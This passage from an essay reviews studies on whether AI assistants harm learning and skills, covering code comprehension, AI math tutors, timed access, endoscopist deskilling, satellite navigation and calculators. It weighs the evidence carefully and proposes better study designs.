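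### Understanding code that AI helped to write

A programmer who can't find a fault may lack the skill or may not know the program. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) examined the second possibility in an experiment with 35 students, academics and professional developers, reported in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Each person wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with a chatbot, and read a description of a third task without doing it. The experimenters then planted errors in both pieces of code and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the person to find them.

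| | Own code | Code written with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Average time spent looking for errors | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |

The chatbot saved people ten minutes of writing but added 30 seconds of searching. They also missed 20 percent of the errors in the code they had written with AI, compared with 11.5 percent in code they had written themselves. The harm from an error that reaches a hospital or a bank could easily outweigh the ten minutes saved. The tasks were also tiny, and some participants expected the difference to grow in larger programs.

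The same people found more errors in the code they had written themselves than in the code they had written with AI, so the difference doesn't show that anyone had become a worse programmer. They knew their own code better, and said they had remembered the original for 59 percent of the errors they found in it, compared with 34 percent in the code written with AI. Rupert's argument against the extended mind used a similar finding, the generation effect, in which people remember sentences better if they made them up themselves. Unfamiliarity with code is easier to fix than a missing skill, because a developer can read the code.

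But she has to realize that she needs to. Of the 33 people who rated their understanding, 18 gave the same rating to both pieces of code. Ten said they checked the AI's code only superficially, and one explained, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." People who had kept more of the chatbot's code, or pasted more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each error.

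The participants used a fairly small model in a chat window, while many developers now use agents that write and edit whole programs. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Nishant Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Students who used a coding agent scored much lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. Chatbot users at least have to decide what to ask for next and where to put the result.

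### A tutor that gives answers and a tutor that gives hints

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues tested two AI tutors in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly a thousand students took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam on similar problems without help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with their books and notes, with a tutor called GPT Base that worked much like ChatGPT, or with one called GPT Tutor that gave hints and withheld the answer.

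The table gives average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with GPT Base did 48 percent better in practice than students with books, but 17 percent worse in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the tutor was working well. The students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam, although they had done about as well as students with books.

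The hints may not be the only reason GPT Tutor prevented the loss. The researchers had also given it the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, while GPT Base had to solve the problems itself and was right only 51 percent of the time, so it may have taught students wrong methods. Bastani and colleagues checked this by comparing problems on which GPT Base made more and fewer errors. Its reasoning errors during practice did not significantly worsen the damage to scores on the matching exam problems, though there was weak evidence that its arithmetic errors did. Students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that the main problem was students using it as a crutch.

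Current models would make far fewer mistakes on high school mathematics, so they would mislead students less often, but copying their answers would also be more rewarding. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores without improving exam results. Its safeguards made it about as good for learning as a textbook, which is much better than GPT Base but worse than its practice scores would lead one to expect.

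### Which arrangements protect learning?

Besides giving hints, a tutor can ask students to try a problem first. KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* describes a tutor that Gregory Kestin built for his own physics course. He instructed it to write only a few sentences at a time, reveal one step at a time, and encourage students to make an attempt before it gave the answer. Kestin credits these rules for the tutor's success, but comparing it with ordinary teaching can't show which rule mattered.

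Some theory supports trying first. Manu Kapur, who studies how people learn from mistakes, calls it "productive failure" when students struggle with a problem, fail, and then learn more from the explanation. The struggle may bring to mind what they already know and show them the limits of that knowledge. He contrasts this with "unproductive success", in which students reach the right answer without understanding it, which is very close to procedural responding. An early attempt may also help people judge themselves more accurately. In Ward's experiments, people who wrote down an answer before searching were less likely to overrate their memories.

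A teacher could control when the assistant is available rather than ask students to hold back. Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) tested this in *Access Timing as Scaffolding* with 105 university students working on reading comprehension. Some could use AI throughout, some could not use it at all, and the rest could use it only when a program allowed it. The researchers had trained the program by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which actions work best. They based the rewards on theories of learning, including productive failure.

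Students with timed access to AI did better on a later test than those with unrestricted access, and judged their own performance more accurately. They also seemed to make fewer errors during the task and finish it sooner than students who had no AI, but the researchers describe this comparison as exploratory. Rotter and colleagues cite an earlier study of critical thinking in which the effect of early or late access depended on how much time people had, so there may be no single best moment to allow access.

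AI can also help people learn without such elaborate controls. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, and those who received no help improved by less than 2 percent. A tutoring system gave this help on particular problems, so learners weren't talking to a chatbot that would do the whole exercise for them.

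*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant differences between AI platforms, types of learning task or lengths of study. These arrangements could still matter, because one student can ask for answers and another for hints while using the same platform for the same task over the same number of weeks. The evidence from Turkey suggests that this difference matters more than which product they use.

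### Can people lose a skill they already have?

None of these trials shows that skills decay, because a student who never learned to solve an equation has not lost that skill. The most discussed evidence of decay comes from a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of endoscopists looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before they began using an AI detection tool, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients. In the next three months, they found them in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without the tool.

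Cash and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool may have led to skill decay, but Margondai and colleagues list several objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Only 19 endoscopists took part, and other measures, such as the number of adenomas found per examination, did not fall significantly. An earlier randomized trial also found that this class of tool didn't improve detection, which makes it harder to explain why doctors would have come to depend on it. The study justifies running a better one, but it is weak evidence that the tool caused skill decay.

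Research on pilots is more established. According to Margondai and colleagues, cockpit automation leaves pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Their minds also wander more. If the same pattern holds for AI, the skills most at risk would be the ones people need when the AI fails.

Satellite navigation affects a skill that many more people have. Rotter and colleagues cite research in which drivers who used it found their way more efficiently at first, but drove more slowly than others when they later had to drive without it. Those drivers may never have learned the route, just as a passenger may not. In 2020, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot looked for a longer-term effect and found that people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and that it declined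 more steeply over three years.

That is the closest thing here to evidence of a basic ability declining, because spatial memory is useful for much more than driving. But Dahmani and Bohbot didn't assign people to use satellite navigation. People who are bad at finding their way have the most reason to use it, and someone whose spatial memory is fading may start to use it more. A three-year follow-up makes the first explanation less convincing but doesn't rule out the second. To find out whether using satellite navigation weakens spatial memory, researchers would have to ask some regular users to give it up for a long time and see whether their spatial memory improved.

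### Why calculators may be a poor guide

People once had similar fears about calculators. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. These findings are the best reason to doubt that a tool must weaken the skills it helps with.

However, a bookkeeper with a calculator still has to decide which tax rate applies, what to multiply by it, and whether the result is plausible, while an AI assistant can do all of that for her. Evan Risko, who co-wrote *Is AI making us stupid?*, told Time (2026) that offloading is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours".

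The range of tasks a tool can do may also matter. A student who relies on a calculator in mathematics still has to construct an argument in history and interpret a poem in English. An AI assistant can help with all three, so a student who relies on one may get less practice at reasoning in every subject.

These differences are plausible, but the experiments do little to confirm them. In two of the three experiments by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 solved fraction problems, which a good calculator can also do. People might have given up just as readily after losing a calculator, so showing that losing AI was worse would have required a third group with calculators. The reading experiment comes closer to testing the worry about reasoning, because a calculator can't interpret a passage.

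The good results in classroom studies of calculators may also depend on when teachers allowed students to use them. If teachers allowed calculators for some tasks and required mental arithmetic for others, the results would be weaker evidence about a student who has an AI assistant on her phone all evening and nobody to tell her when to put it away.

### Basic abilities and the long run

Cash and colleagues are optimistic about basic abilities largely because of research into cognitive training. People who practise a memory task get better at that task, but rarely at different ones. The researchers reason that if so much practice does little to improve working memory in general, avoiding some practice may do little to harm it.

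The argument is reasonable, but training and disuse need not have equal and opposite effects. A fit athlete gains little from an extra hour of training but loses a great deal from a month in bed. Someone who hands over her tax calculations still uses her working memory to follow a conversation or cook a meal, but this is less reassuring as people hand over more kinds of thinking. Cash and colleagues also point out that schooling seems to raise basic abilities modestly, and they leave open whether long-term offloading could affect those abilities too, especially in early childhood. In *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026), Umberto León Domínguez compares complex intellectual abilities to basketball, which nobody learns without playing. The comparison fits planning an essay better than holding a phone number in mind.

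In a much-publicized 2025 study, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays, and found the weakest connectivity in those who used ChatGPT. This suggests that the ChatGPT users were doing less mental work at the time, but it doesn't settle whether relying on AI weakens people's abilities. The study's evidence about lasting effects comes from a final session with only 18 people, and other researchers have since published a critique of its analysis and reporting.

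Population studies give mixed results. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests that habitual offloading could in theory use up "cognitive reserve", the spare capacity that helps people withstand ageing and disease. But it finds that social and economic circumstances often influence both how people use technology and how well they think. The lower risk in the meta-analysis is also hard to attribute to technology, because people may stop using computers when their memory begins to fail.

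The experiments with AI are far too short to help answer this question. The table shows how long people used AI in each experiment and when they took the test without it.

| Study | Time using AI | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Part of a session of about 15 minutes | Immediately |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately |
| Oertel and colleagues | About 15 minutes | Later in the same session |
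| Bastani and colleagues | Practice periods in four 90-minute sessions | At the end of each session |

Barcaui tested what students remembered after 45 days, but even that is short compared with an apprenticeship.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is hard to get. Controlled studies can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. AI companies' records cover enormous numbers of people but show how they use the abilities they have, not whether they are acquiring new ones. Rismanchian and colleagues came closest to combining scale with a measure of learning by using supervised mathematics tests, but they couldn't tell which students had used AI.

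An employer could run a better study. A large accountancy firm, for example, could randomly require half of its new trainees to attempt each calculation before consulting the AI assistant, and let the other half consult it whenever they liked. After a year, it could test all the trainees' tax calculations and working memory without AI. A difference in the calculations alone would support Cash and colleagues' distinction, while a difference in working memory would be a reason to worry about abilities well beyond tax calculation.
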